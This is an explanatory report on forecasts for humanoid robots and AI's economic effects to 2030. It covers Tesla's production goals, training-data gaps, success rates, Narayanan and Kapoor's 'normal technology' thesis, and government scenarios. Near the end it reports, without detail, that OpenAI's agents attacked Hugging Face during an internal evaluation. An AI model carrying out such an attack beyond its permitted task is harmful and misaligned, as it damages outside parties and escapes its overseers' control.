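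Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that its Fremont line had made its first robots to production standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). The new target of 20,000 a week would amount to 1.04 million a year. iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides* notes that Tesla has not disclosed how many it makes now. Unconfirmed supply-chain reports had suggested a plan for 1,000 a week by the end of September. Even if Tesla had reached that rate, it would have to double its output every three and a half months to meet the new target.

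These targets concern production, and a factory could meet them with robots that do little useful work. Musk concedes that the robots' hands, working life and software for open-ended tasks all need improvement. Tesla also depends on scarce rare-earth magnets from China and plans to start with dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs (*Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии*, 2026). Musk's forecast about capability is much bolder. He predicts that robots will outperform human surgeons by about 2030, but he has not said which operations would count or who would judge them.

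Tesla's shareholders profit if investors believe these forecasts. In January 2026, much of the company's $1.39 trillion market value rested on hopes for robots and self-driving cars, according to Yeniçağ's *20 bin dolarlık gelecek*. Its existing business does less to justify that value. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was almost unchanged from a year earlier and profit fell by 43% as Tesla spent heavily on robots and AI, according to РБК-Украина's *20 тысяч Optimus еженедельно*.

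### Promises of home robots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. He set no test for whether the forecast came true, and industrial robots have done real tasks for sixty years. He could have meant that some robot would complete a new chore in a new place, which companies can already show, or that a family could leave a robot alone with the housework, which nobody has come close to achieving.

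The start-up Figure said in early 2025 that it would begin testing robots in homes that year, two years earlier than planned. Another start-up, 1X, began taking orders in October 2025 for a $20,000 home humanoid, with first deliveries due in 2026. For chores the robot has not learned, 1X offered to have an employee in a headset operate it remotely. Delivery dates alone are therefore weak evidence of what home robots can do, because a person could be doing much of a delivered robot's work.

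### Bank forecasts

Investment banks forecast deployment, measured in shipments and revenue. Goldman Sachs at first expected a humanoid robot market of at least $6 billion within 10 to 15 years. In *Humanoid robot*, Goldman Sachs estimated that humanoids would fill 4% of the US manufacturing labor shortage by 2030. An early outlook from the bank suggested that the robots could make economic sense in factories between 2025 and 2028 and for consumers between 2030 and 2035.

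In January 2024 the bank raised its 2035 forecast to $38 billion and quadrupled its estimate of annual shipments to 1.4 million. Goldman Sachs (2024) attributed the increases partly to faster progress in AI and a 40% fall in the cost of materials. The shipment forecast has hardly changed since. *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (Goldman Sachs, 2026) forecasts that Korean companies will have a part in 412,000 robots in 2035, or 30% of world production, which implies a world total of about 1.37 million. If Tesla met its own target, it would be producing robots at three-quarters of that rate eight years earlier.

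Goldman Sachs's short-range forecast has held up fairly well. In March 2024 the bank expected the industry to ship 3,500 humanoids that year and 20,000 in 2025, according to Wallstreetcn's *Goldman Sachs* (2024). It now estimates that China had 10,000 to 15,000 humanoids in place as of 2025, while the United States and South Korea each had hundreds. The forecast of 20,000 looks somewhat high, although the comparison is inexact because it covered one year's shipments rather than robots in place.

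Forecasts for 2035 differ by a factor of two. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 700,000 in 2035. It finds that annual shipments are still below 100,000 and that no employer uses humanoid workers at scale. Small trials, subsidies and partnerships account for most of the demand, according to Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15 billion by 2035*. In 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast slow adoption until the mid-2030s but more than a billion humanoids by 2050.

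Banks can earn fees from the companies they write about, and Goldman Sachs warns investors of this possible conflict of interest in its January 2024 report. The banks' forecasts could come true because people start calling more kinds of robot humanoid. Brooks expects plenty of "humanoid" robots by about 2040, many of them with wheels, two-fingered grippers or a third arm. These would count towards shipments, but they would not be the general replacement for human workers that Musk describes.

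### How robots learn to handle objects

Many of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers often start with a model already trained on text and pictures from the internet. It may be able to recognize a mug, but developers still have to train it to pick one up.

Developers get examples of movement in several ways:

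- **Remote operation:** A person steers the robot through a task, often hundreds of times, while it records its camera images and the position of every joint. Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, from a venture capital firm, puts the cost at more than $100 an hour.
- **Human demonstrations:** People do chores while they wear cameras or sensors on their hands. This costs less, but the developer has to translate human movements into robot ones.
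- **Internet video:** The supply is enormous, but a flat picture does not record exact finger positions or forces.
- **Simulation:** A robot practises in a virtual world, where it can repeat a task millions of times.
- **Reinforcement learning:** Once a robot has learned from examples, rewarded practice can make it faster than the person who taught it.

Optimists expect robots to improve as language models did, because more data and larger models made language models better in a predictable way. The start-up Generalist claims to have found the same pattern in robotics. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gives the error as

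*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^α

where *D* is the amount of training data, and *D*c and α are constants that the company fits for each task. If α were 0.2, halving the error would take 2⁵ = 32 times as much data, and if it were 0.1, it would take 1,024 times as much. The error also measures how well the model predicts the next movement in a recording. Success on real robots rose with more data too, but a smooth fall in prediction error does not reveal when a robot will stop dropping glasses.

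### Brooks on touch and falling robots

Brooks argues that most companies are collecting the wrong data. He singles out Figure and Tesla, which both announced in 2025 that they would teach robots mainly from video of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at each fingertip, and video records none of what they sense. In one laboratory film, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After her fingertips are numbed, she fumbles and drops matches and takes four times as long.

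Brooks also disputes the comparison with language models. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from data that engineers already knew how to record and encode in a useful form. Nobody has an equivalent way to record, transmit and replay touch. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, after September 2035.

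Readers of Brooks's essay raised two good objections. One pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and could not do many factory jobs, such as finding an unseen part by feel. Another reader noted that sceptics once thought machines could not master language without experiencing the things words describe. The success of language models weakens any claim that machines must learn as people do. But a robot has to apply the right force as well as predict a plausible movement, and video is a much less complete source of training data for a robot hand than text is for a language model.

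The argument is strongest against robots that learn from video alone, and Brooks told one reader that he did not object to other kinds of sensors. Researchers are already collecting data from such sensors. At MIT, Daniela Rus's group records fingertip pressure, muscle movements and gaze while volunteers chop vegetables and pour liquids, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*.

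Brooks's other objection is about safety. A walking humanoid uses powerful motors to keep its balance, and if it falls anyway, its metal legs can hit someone hard. Larger humanoids are more dangerous than small ones because doubling every length of a robot multiplies its mass by eight, so the same movements take eight times the energy. A fall releases about 16 times the energy, because the mass also drops from twice the height. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot.

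A commenter speaking for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied that factories already keep many robots in separate work areas. The company expected to need about two years to make a robot safe enough to work outside them. Fencing robots off works in some factories, but not in a home or a hospital. A wheeled base that cannot tip over would also help, but the robot could not climb stairs.

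### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that robots lack data of every kind. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that train a large AI model. Text alone can give a figure of that size. Suppose that a model learns from 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and that each token is about three-quarters of a word. A person who reads 250 words a minute, day and night, would need

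15 × 10¹² × 0.75 / 250 = 4.5 × 10¹⁰ minutes ≈ 86,000 years

The largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, and teams had taken a little under a year to collect it. At that pace, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

Goldberg doubts that simulation and online video can fill the data gap. Robots have learned to walk and do backflips in simulation, but an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet extract finger movements from it precisely enough. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful at one job, so that they collect data while they earn money. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort parcels. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025),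 he says capable humanoids will not arrive in two years, five years "or even 10 years".

Companies have since collected much more data than Goldberg's figure of one year. Generalist had 270,000 hours in November 2025 and half a million by April 2026, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world recordings.

| Data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's estimate for a large AI model | 877 million | 100,000 |
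| YouTube | 307 million | 35,000 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 |
| Ambi Robotics | 193,000 | 22 |
| Xiaomi | Over 100,000 | Over 11 |

At about 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would take some 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's total. If its collection doubled every year, it would take about 11 years, until 2037, so the growth rate matters much more than today's gap. Money is a less serious obstacle than "100,000 years" suggests. At Wing's figure of $100 an hour, 877 million hours of remote operation would cost about $88 billion, roughly an eighth of what four technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

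*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, an essay by a roboticist, gives a far more optimistic estimate. It sets a smaller goal of two trillion tokens and assumes that a robot records ten useful tokens per second. One robot would need about 6,300 years of continuous work, or 70,000 years allowing for idle time and useless recordings. A thousand robots would need 70 years. The essay then assumes that simulation and human video each cut the time by a factor of ten, which leaves 0.7 years.

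The last step overcounts the data. Ten years of simulation and ten of human video for each robot-year make 21 years of data, not 100, so the answer should be 70 / 21 ≈ 3.3 years. That would still be quick for a project that the essay estimates would cost about a billion dollars. But this figure also assumes that simulated and human data are as useful as robot data, which Goldberg disputes. The same doubt applies to Generalist's hours, since nearly all of them come from people wearing sensors.

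Nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a language model. Goldberg suspects it needs more, because physical work is harder. But a robot that folds laundry doesn't need most of what a chatbot learns. At a debate in May 2025, Rus and her MIT colleague Russ Tedrake argued that data would be the key to robotics, while three other roboticists defended mathematical models of motion and force. Tedrake thought robots would probably need both and that the work "may take decades", according to MIT CSAIL.

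### Success in unfamiliar homes

Tesla promised in October that within two months it would publish a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. A demonstration video shows that a robot can do a task at least once, but viewers cannot know how many attempts failed or whether someone arranged the room. Trials in homes new to the robot are better evidence.

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, ran the best-known trials of this kind. In April 2025 its model π0.5 cleaned kitchens and tidied bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, succeeding roughly 50% to 80% of the time depending on the task. TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025) reports that the company wanted a success rate of 98% to 99% before it sold to consumers and called 15 years a realistic timeline. A robot given ten chores a day would fail at two to five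 of them daily at the 2025 rates, and at one every five to ten days at the target rate.

Physical Intelligence (2026) reports in *π0.7* that its later model of that name follows spoken-style instructions in unfamiliar places, including multi-step tasks with kitchen appliances. The model can also transfer some skills to a type of robot it has not practised on. OODA Loop's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain* adds that a person can talk the robot through a task it never learned. This is progress towards general-purpose robots, though a robot that needs coaching saves its owner little time.

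Brooks had cited a challenge from his colleague Benjie Holson, who listed 15 tasks that an eight-year-old could do but robots could not, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that it had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks in response, after giving its model extra training. The result counts against the claim that today's methods cannot produce dexterity at all, but not against Brooks's prediction that robots would fail to generalise beyond the tasks they practise.

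Tests with published designs show how uncertain such success rates are. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) tested one robot on putting objects into a refrigerator and another on cleaning a stove, with familiar and unfamiliar objects. Each model got 15 attempts per setting. If a robot succeeds in 12 of 15 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 52% to 96%. Xiaomi's model completed 57% of tasks on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household chores, beating the previous record by more than ten percentage points.

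*VLA-REPLICA* (2026), an independent study, tested seven models on a cheap robot arm in more than 800 runs of 90 seconds each. One older model, ACT, succeeded in 18% of runs under familiar conditions and 8% under new ones. It folded a towel in two of five attempts under familiar conditions and in none under new ones. These results show how much a small change of setting can lower the success rate of a model that has only memorised its examples, but ACT is far from the best system available, so they do not show what robots can do in 2026.

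### Reliability over a working shift

Robots do much better when they repeat one task. In April 2026 Generalist reported that its model GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average, compared with 64% for its previous model and 19% for a model without the large training set. Each task needed only about one hour of robot data. GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds, down from about 34, and folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help.

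The company chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, and it admits that GEN-1 does not reach 99% on everything it has tried. Folding 86 shirts in a row is also weaker evidence than it looks. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would have a 42% chance of doing it, so a company that filmed several attempts could expect to get a perfect one. GEN-1's 1,800 blocks in a row are much more convincing, because a robot with that success rate would almost never manage it.

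Even a 99% success rate may be too low for a robot that works alone. At 12.1 seconds per box, it would fail about every 20 minutes, or 24 times in an eight-hour shift. A failure matters little if the robot detects the mistake and tries again, but if it jams the line, someone has to be nearby to clear it.

The most useful results come from customers' premises. In February 2026, two partners of Physical Intelligence reported on their robots' paid work. A Weave Robotics robot at a laundry, Sea Breeze Cleaners, worked on its own 92% of the time, and another robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse with little human help, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Weave explains in a post for Physical Intelligence that remote specialists step in when the laundry robot gets stuck. At 92% autonomy, each robot needs about 38 minutes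 of help in an eight-hour shift, so one specialist could look after at most 12 robots, and fewer if several got stuck at once.

Figure ran the best-known factory pilot, at a BMW plant in South Carolina. In November 2025 the company said that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months, in about 1,250 hours of operation, or roughly 72 parts an hour. This was a single task that a conventional robot arm could probably also do. The pilot showed that a humanoid can keep up with a production line, but it didn't test Figure's claim that the human shape lets a robot switch between many jobs.

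Physical Intelligence began selling access to its models in October 2026, and investors had reportedly valued it at $11.5 billion earlier that year, according to Sacra. Both Physical Intelligence and Generalist have reason to publish their best results. Goldberg and Brooks have opposing interests, since their companies sell warehouse robots that do not depend on humanoids succeeding.

### From robots shipped to hours of work

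Goldman Sachs's figures of 20,000 humanoid shipments in 2025 and 1.4 million in 2035 imply growth of about 53% a year. At that rate, makers would ship about 167,000 humanoids in 2030 and 425,000 in total from 2026 to 2030. Forecasting the economic effect of these shipments would require further assumptions about how much work each robot does.

Suppose that all 425,000 still work in 2030. If a robot runs for *H* hours a year at a fraction *v* of human speed, and needs *s* hours of human help per hour, it replaces

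*H* × (*v* − *s*) / 2,000

full-time workers, each of whom works 2,000 hours a year. A middle case might be 16 hours a day for 300 days, half of human speed, and the 8% of human help from the laundry trial. Each robot then does 4,800 × (0.5 − 0.08) ≈ 2,000 hours of work, the same as one person.

| | Cautious | Middle | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of operation a year | 2,000 | 4,800 | 7,000 |
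| Speed compared with a person | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Human help per hour | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Workers replaced per robot | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Workers replaced by 425,000 robots | 42,500 | 428,000 | 1.46 million |
| Cost per hour of human-equivalent work | $31 | $7.50 | $1.70 |

The same shipments can thus replace 34 times as many workers under one set of assumptions as under another. The United States employs more than 160 million people, so in the middle case humanoids would do less than 0.3% of the country's work even if all of them worked there. On the same assumptions, a year of Tesla's output at 20,000 robots a week would add the labour of about a million workers, still less than 1% of the US total.

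The costs in the last row assume that a robot sells for $25,000 (the middle of Musk's range) and lasts three years, and that a human helper earns $25 an hour. They leave out electricity, repairs and installation. In the cautious case, the robot costs more than the person it replaces. The robot's price matters less than how long it lasts. In the middle case, a robot would cost about $14 per hour of useful work if it wore out after one year, and about $46 if it wore out after three months.

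## Narayanan and Kapoor: AI as a normal technology

Robot sales are a poor guide to how much work robots do, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the same is true of software. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy as electricity did, but over decades, even if the technology improves very fast. Their forecast is about deployment and economic effect, so it is compatible with almost any forecast of capability.

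Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can control, and that it will spread much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They don't mean that AI is minor.

### Four stages and what slows them

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic change into four stages. Narayanan illustrated them with software engineering in a July 2026 keynote, which AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

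| Stage | Example in software engineering | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent methods | Language models | Computing power, cost, attachment to familiar ideas |
| Companies build applications | Coding agents | Unreliable results, slow testing in real conditions |
| People adopt them | Programmers learn to supervise agents | Habits and the time it takes to learn |
| Institutions adapt | Companies might write their own software instead of buying it | Reorganisation, law, agreement among many parties |

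Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends least on the first stage, because they say economic change would be slow even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. They also doubt that rapid growth in the number of AI papers means equally rapid progress, because it is harder for new ideas to gain acceptance in crowded fields.

The second stage is slow when developers can learn only from real use and mistakes can do serious harm. A chess program can improve by playing itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because companies had to show that each improvement worked on the road before they could safely drive more miles. Testing can also mislead developers. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was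 whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who already suspected sepsis.

Narayanan's team has since tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. An AI agent that completes 70% of its tasks might succeed every time on the same 70%, so a company could safely assign it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, so somebody would have to check all its work. Among models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

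The last stage takes longest because no single user can complete it. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the harm the delay does. In his keynote Narayanan said this stage takes decades and had not really started, even in software engineering. Brooks reaches a similar forecast using his four time scales.

### Factory electrification

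Before electricity, one large steam engine drove a whole factory through gears and belts, so machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with electric power but kept the layout, which saved little. Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, adds that this could make a business look less productive, because it was paying for electrical equipment in a plant designed for steam. The large gains came when engineers moved power to wherever it was needed and rearranged factories around the production line. Employers then also had to change how they hired and trained workers.

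Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but factory electrification took about 40 years to reach 50%, and Buteau reports that national productivity growth did not accelerate before then. According to IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam also came late, only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small share of the economy.

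The comparison with electricity is older than modern AI. David (1989) used it in *Computer and Dynamo* to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor. That supports the idea of a delay, though a shorter one than electricity's.

Software might spread faster still, because the 40 years included the time it took the country to build an electricity supply and factories to learn how to use it. Central power stations did not overtake factories' own generators until the early 1920s. AI companies can deliver a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day over existing networks. Businesses can use it without rebuilding their premises, and a new company can organise itself around AI from the start.

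Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, accept part of this objection. They had attributed the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast to a cognitive bias, and now say they were wrong. People used to get access to a technology gradually, but now they have to decide whether to use each new feature as soon as it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor think instant delivery has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people and organisations still take as long to change as they did before.

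Narayanan and Kapoor give no measurement for "slightly", and one is hard to get from history because the two delays overlapped. Electrification is good evidence that a technology can be widely available for years before it raises productivity, but much weaker evidence that the delay will be 40 years again.

### What the thesis implies for 2030

Narayanan and Kapoor give no scenario for 2030. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". Their framework implies that by 2030 AI may be far more capable and more widely used, but that few organisations will have rebuilt their work around it.

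If AI use at work grows as LEAP's experts expect, it might raise output by a total of about 3.5% by 2030, or 0.6 percentage points a year. Economists would notice the difference, but most people would still have jobs much like today's.

The thesis is hard to refute, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. They admit that its core is almost a tautology to people who already agree. Mass layoffs across many occupations soon after AI reached some level of ability would count strongly against it, as would a sudden jump in productivity across the whole economy.

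Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) has since found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed a similar test in their 2025 essay because people often give to charity willingly, so this result does not strictly refute their prediction about persuasion. But it weakens their reason for it, which was that people already persuade about as well as is possible.

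Narayanan and Kapoor have made their thesis more conditional since 2025. In the original essay, they considered self-improving AI and still expected slow economic change. In a footnote to their September 2025 guide, they concede that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. In July 2026 Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" something like that causes a break with the past. He still expects transformation to take decades, "not months or years", as he told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. He and Kapoor have also worked on a joint statement with people who wrote *AI 2027*.

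### Users, hours and output

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the 100 million people who tried ChatGPT in its first two months or so were curious early adopters, and that the total apparently only doubled over the following year. People also don't always use the features they have access to. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

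Figures for businesses have the same weakness. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share kept rising by four points every eight months from August 2026, it would reach 50% in spring 2031. But new technologies often follow an S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant percentage each period. That ratio rose by 28%, from 18/82 to 22/78. If it kept growing at that rate, half of firms would be using AI in about 40 months, at the end of 2029.

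On that curve, half of US firms would be using AI seven years after ChatGPT's release, whereas factory electrification took forty years to reach the same share. But the two figures count different levels of use, because a firm counts as a user even if only one employee drafts emails with AI, while a factory that ran on electric power used it all day.

Hours of use are more informative than the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. "AI as Normal Technology" reports that this raised productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a 25% improvement per hour of use. The kind of use also matters. In a survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis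 in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

Large companies are adopting AI agents faster than they are profiting from them. McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This fits the pattern of electrification, in which businesses bought new equipment before they knew how to use it. Profit is an imperfect test, though, because if every company in an industry saves money with AI, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

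Software engineering is a stricter test, since programmers adopted AI early and few regulations limit their use of it. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) compare the job to a sandwich. Programmers decide what to build, write the code, and deliver it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. AI speeds up the middle layer, coding, which Narayanan estimates was only about a third of the work.

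Their account can be compared with a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan (2026) describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. If writing code takes a third of the time and becomes 2.8 times as fast, total output is multiplied by

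1 / (2/3 + (1/3) / 2.8) ≈ 1.27

That is a gain of 27%, close to the 30% observed. Even if AI wrote code instantly, the gain would be only 50%. The match may be partly luck, because the one third is a guess and more coding activity is not the same as faster coding. That limit disappears if AI also learns to do the deciding and delivering. Narayanan thinks those layers are growing instead, because people have more code to plan for and check.

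The employment data are more mixed. Narayanan says that every company his team examined that blamed AI for layoffs was also under financial pressure. He adds that the number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted a decade ago that they would nearly disappear in five years. Cheaper scans create demand for more scans. The 2025 essay listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses, but the 2026 keynote described their employment as more or less stable.

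Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement of workers in payroll data. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A company can stop hiring beginners without redesigning anything, so this effect could appear long before the adaptation stage is complete. Other changes in hiring since the pandemic may explain some of the gap. If AI explains most of it, the forecast of "decades" is too slow for people starting their careers.

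Revenue is the hardest evidence to reconcile with slow change. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and Reuters reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The industry's total revenue of about $100 billion a year is only about 0.1% of world output, but it has been growing roughly fivefold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $2.5 trillion, or around 2%. Customers might pay $100 billion for experiments that have not yet made them more productive, but they would be unlikely to pay $2.5 trillion, so revenue on that scale in 2028 would be strong evidence against the thesis.

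### Objections and replies

AI could speed up its own adoption. An AI agent can connect itself to a company's databases, write instructions for staff and suggest a new way to organise the work, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign a factory. People still do much of this work, and OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models. If agents could do these engineers' jobs, a company might finish in weeks what now takes a year.

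Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles lie outside the technology. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI agent has to learn it separately in each company. Clinical trials still take years however quickly AI designs a drug. In law, faster work on both sides may produce more litigation instead of cheaper justice. This reply is convincing for medicine and government but weaker for accounting, marketing or software, where a manager can change how people work without asking a regulator.

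AI companies can also use their own models without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its own software. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* questions whether AI progress has to wait for lessons from real-world use. The parts of AI research whose results a computer can check automatically may be more like chess than driving.

Narayanan takes this possibility seriously but thinks "recursive self-improvement" covers very different achievements. One is a model testing thousands of small changes to its own design and keeping the best, a form of automated search that researchers have done for years. Another is replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide, where he expects AI to lag because nobody can score creativity automatically. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two unpublished research questions.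 The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. The study covered only two questions, and the model it used has since been overtaken. Narayanan also argues that even successful self-improvement would not remove the obstacles to using AI in the rest of the economy.

A third objection is that averages can miss the uses that matter most. An estimate that AI accounts for 4% of work hours counts an hour spent on a major discovery or a cyberattack the same as an hour spent on meeting notes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, which gives society time to respond. They recommend ordinary defences, such as monitoring AI systems and limiting their access to what they need.

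The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a counterexample, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal evaluation, before any customer had adopted anything. It is more relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's views about safety than to their economic forecast, and they say readers can accept one without the other. Companies may still be slow to reorganise their work even if a few hundred agents in a laboratory can do serious damage.

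## OECD and UK government scenarios for 2030

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, but a government that plans only for slow change will be unprepared if they are wrong. Training doctors and building power stations take years, so officials have to make some decisions about the 2030s before forecasters agree. The OECD and the UK government have therefore described several possible futures instead of predicting one.

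In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published four scenarios for AI progress in a working paper, which does not represent the organisation's official views. In June the British government published five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The OECD's scenarios are about capability, while the British ones also cover deployment and economic effects.

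### Planning without probabilities

A scenario describes a future that its writer considers plausible, unlike a forecast such as a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, which can eventually be scored. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) give no probabilities in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* because they think too little is known about what will drive AI progress. The Government Office for Science also puts likelihoods outside the scope of its work. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which people do not know the range of possible outcomes and more data will not resolve the uncertainty.

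Planners can still use scenarios to find options that work tolerably well in every future. Suppose a government is deciding whether to retrain office workers before AI takes their jobs. The figures below are invented. "Regret" means the extra cost compared with the best choice for that future.

| Option | Cost if few jobs go | Cost if many jobs go | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0 | £10 billion | £8 billion |
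| Full programme now | £2 billion | £2 billion | £2 billion |
| Pilot that can expand later | £0.3 billion | £3.3 billion | £1.3 billion |

A planner who wants to avoid an expensive mistake can choose the pilot without knowing how likely either future is. Minimising average cost does require a probability, because the full programme costs less on average than the pilot only if the chance of large job losses is above 57%. The scenarios provide no basis for estimating that chance.

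The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. Officials can test a policy against all five futures, choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, or ask how an unexpected shock would change their plans.

### The OECD's indicators and scenarios

The OECD rates the best AI systems on nine abilities, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024, AI was at level 3 for language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. It was at level 2 for social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking (which includes checking one's own reasoning); physical manipulation; and robotic intelligence.

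The rating for physical manipulation depends on which movements a robot can make, which objects it can handle, and how well it copes with changing surroundings and time pressure. Robotic intelligence is the broader ability to act independently in a natural environment, which includes dealing with people, uncertainty and ethical questions.

Hobbs and colleagues give hypothetical levels for each scenario. They also extend trends in the length of task that AI completes half the time:

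| Scenario for 2030 | Physical manipulation | Robotic intelligence | Software | Simulated robotics | Driving without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 2 | 2 | 4 hours | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Progress slows | 2 | 2 | 2 days | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Progress continues | 3 | 3 | 24 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| Progress accelerates | 4 | 4 | Over 1 month | Over 1 month | 1 day |

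Each scenario has a historical precedent. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, and the discovery of new antibiotics slowed after the 1960s. Computer chips kept doubling in power about every two years for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster and faster from 2000 to 2020. Deployment can continue after capability plateaus, as in the first scenario, where companies keep finding new uses for the AI they already have.

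Robots do not reach human level in any of the four main scenarios. If progress accelerates, AI matches people on the seven other abilities, and robots can handle complex tasks in many industries but mostly still do them worse than people. The simulated tasks are a poor guide to what robots can do, because a system that can complete a month-long task with a simulated arm may still struggle with a real arm.

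Driving improves the least because the forecast uses data from Tesla's driver-assistance system, for which the time between interventions has doubled only every 20 months. If each car had a 50% chance of driving for 24 hours without help, and interventions came at a steady rate, people would still have to intervene about 700 times a day for every 1,000 cars driving around the clock.

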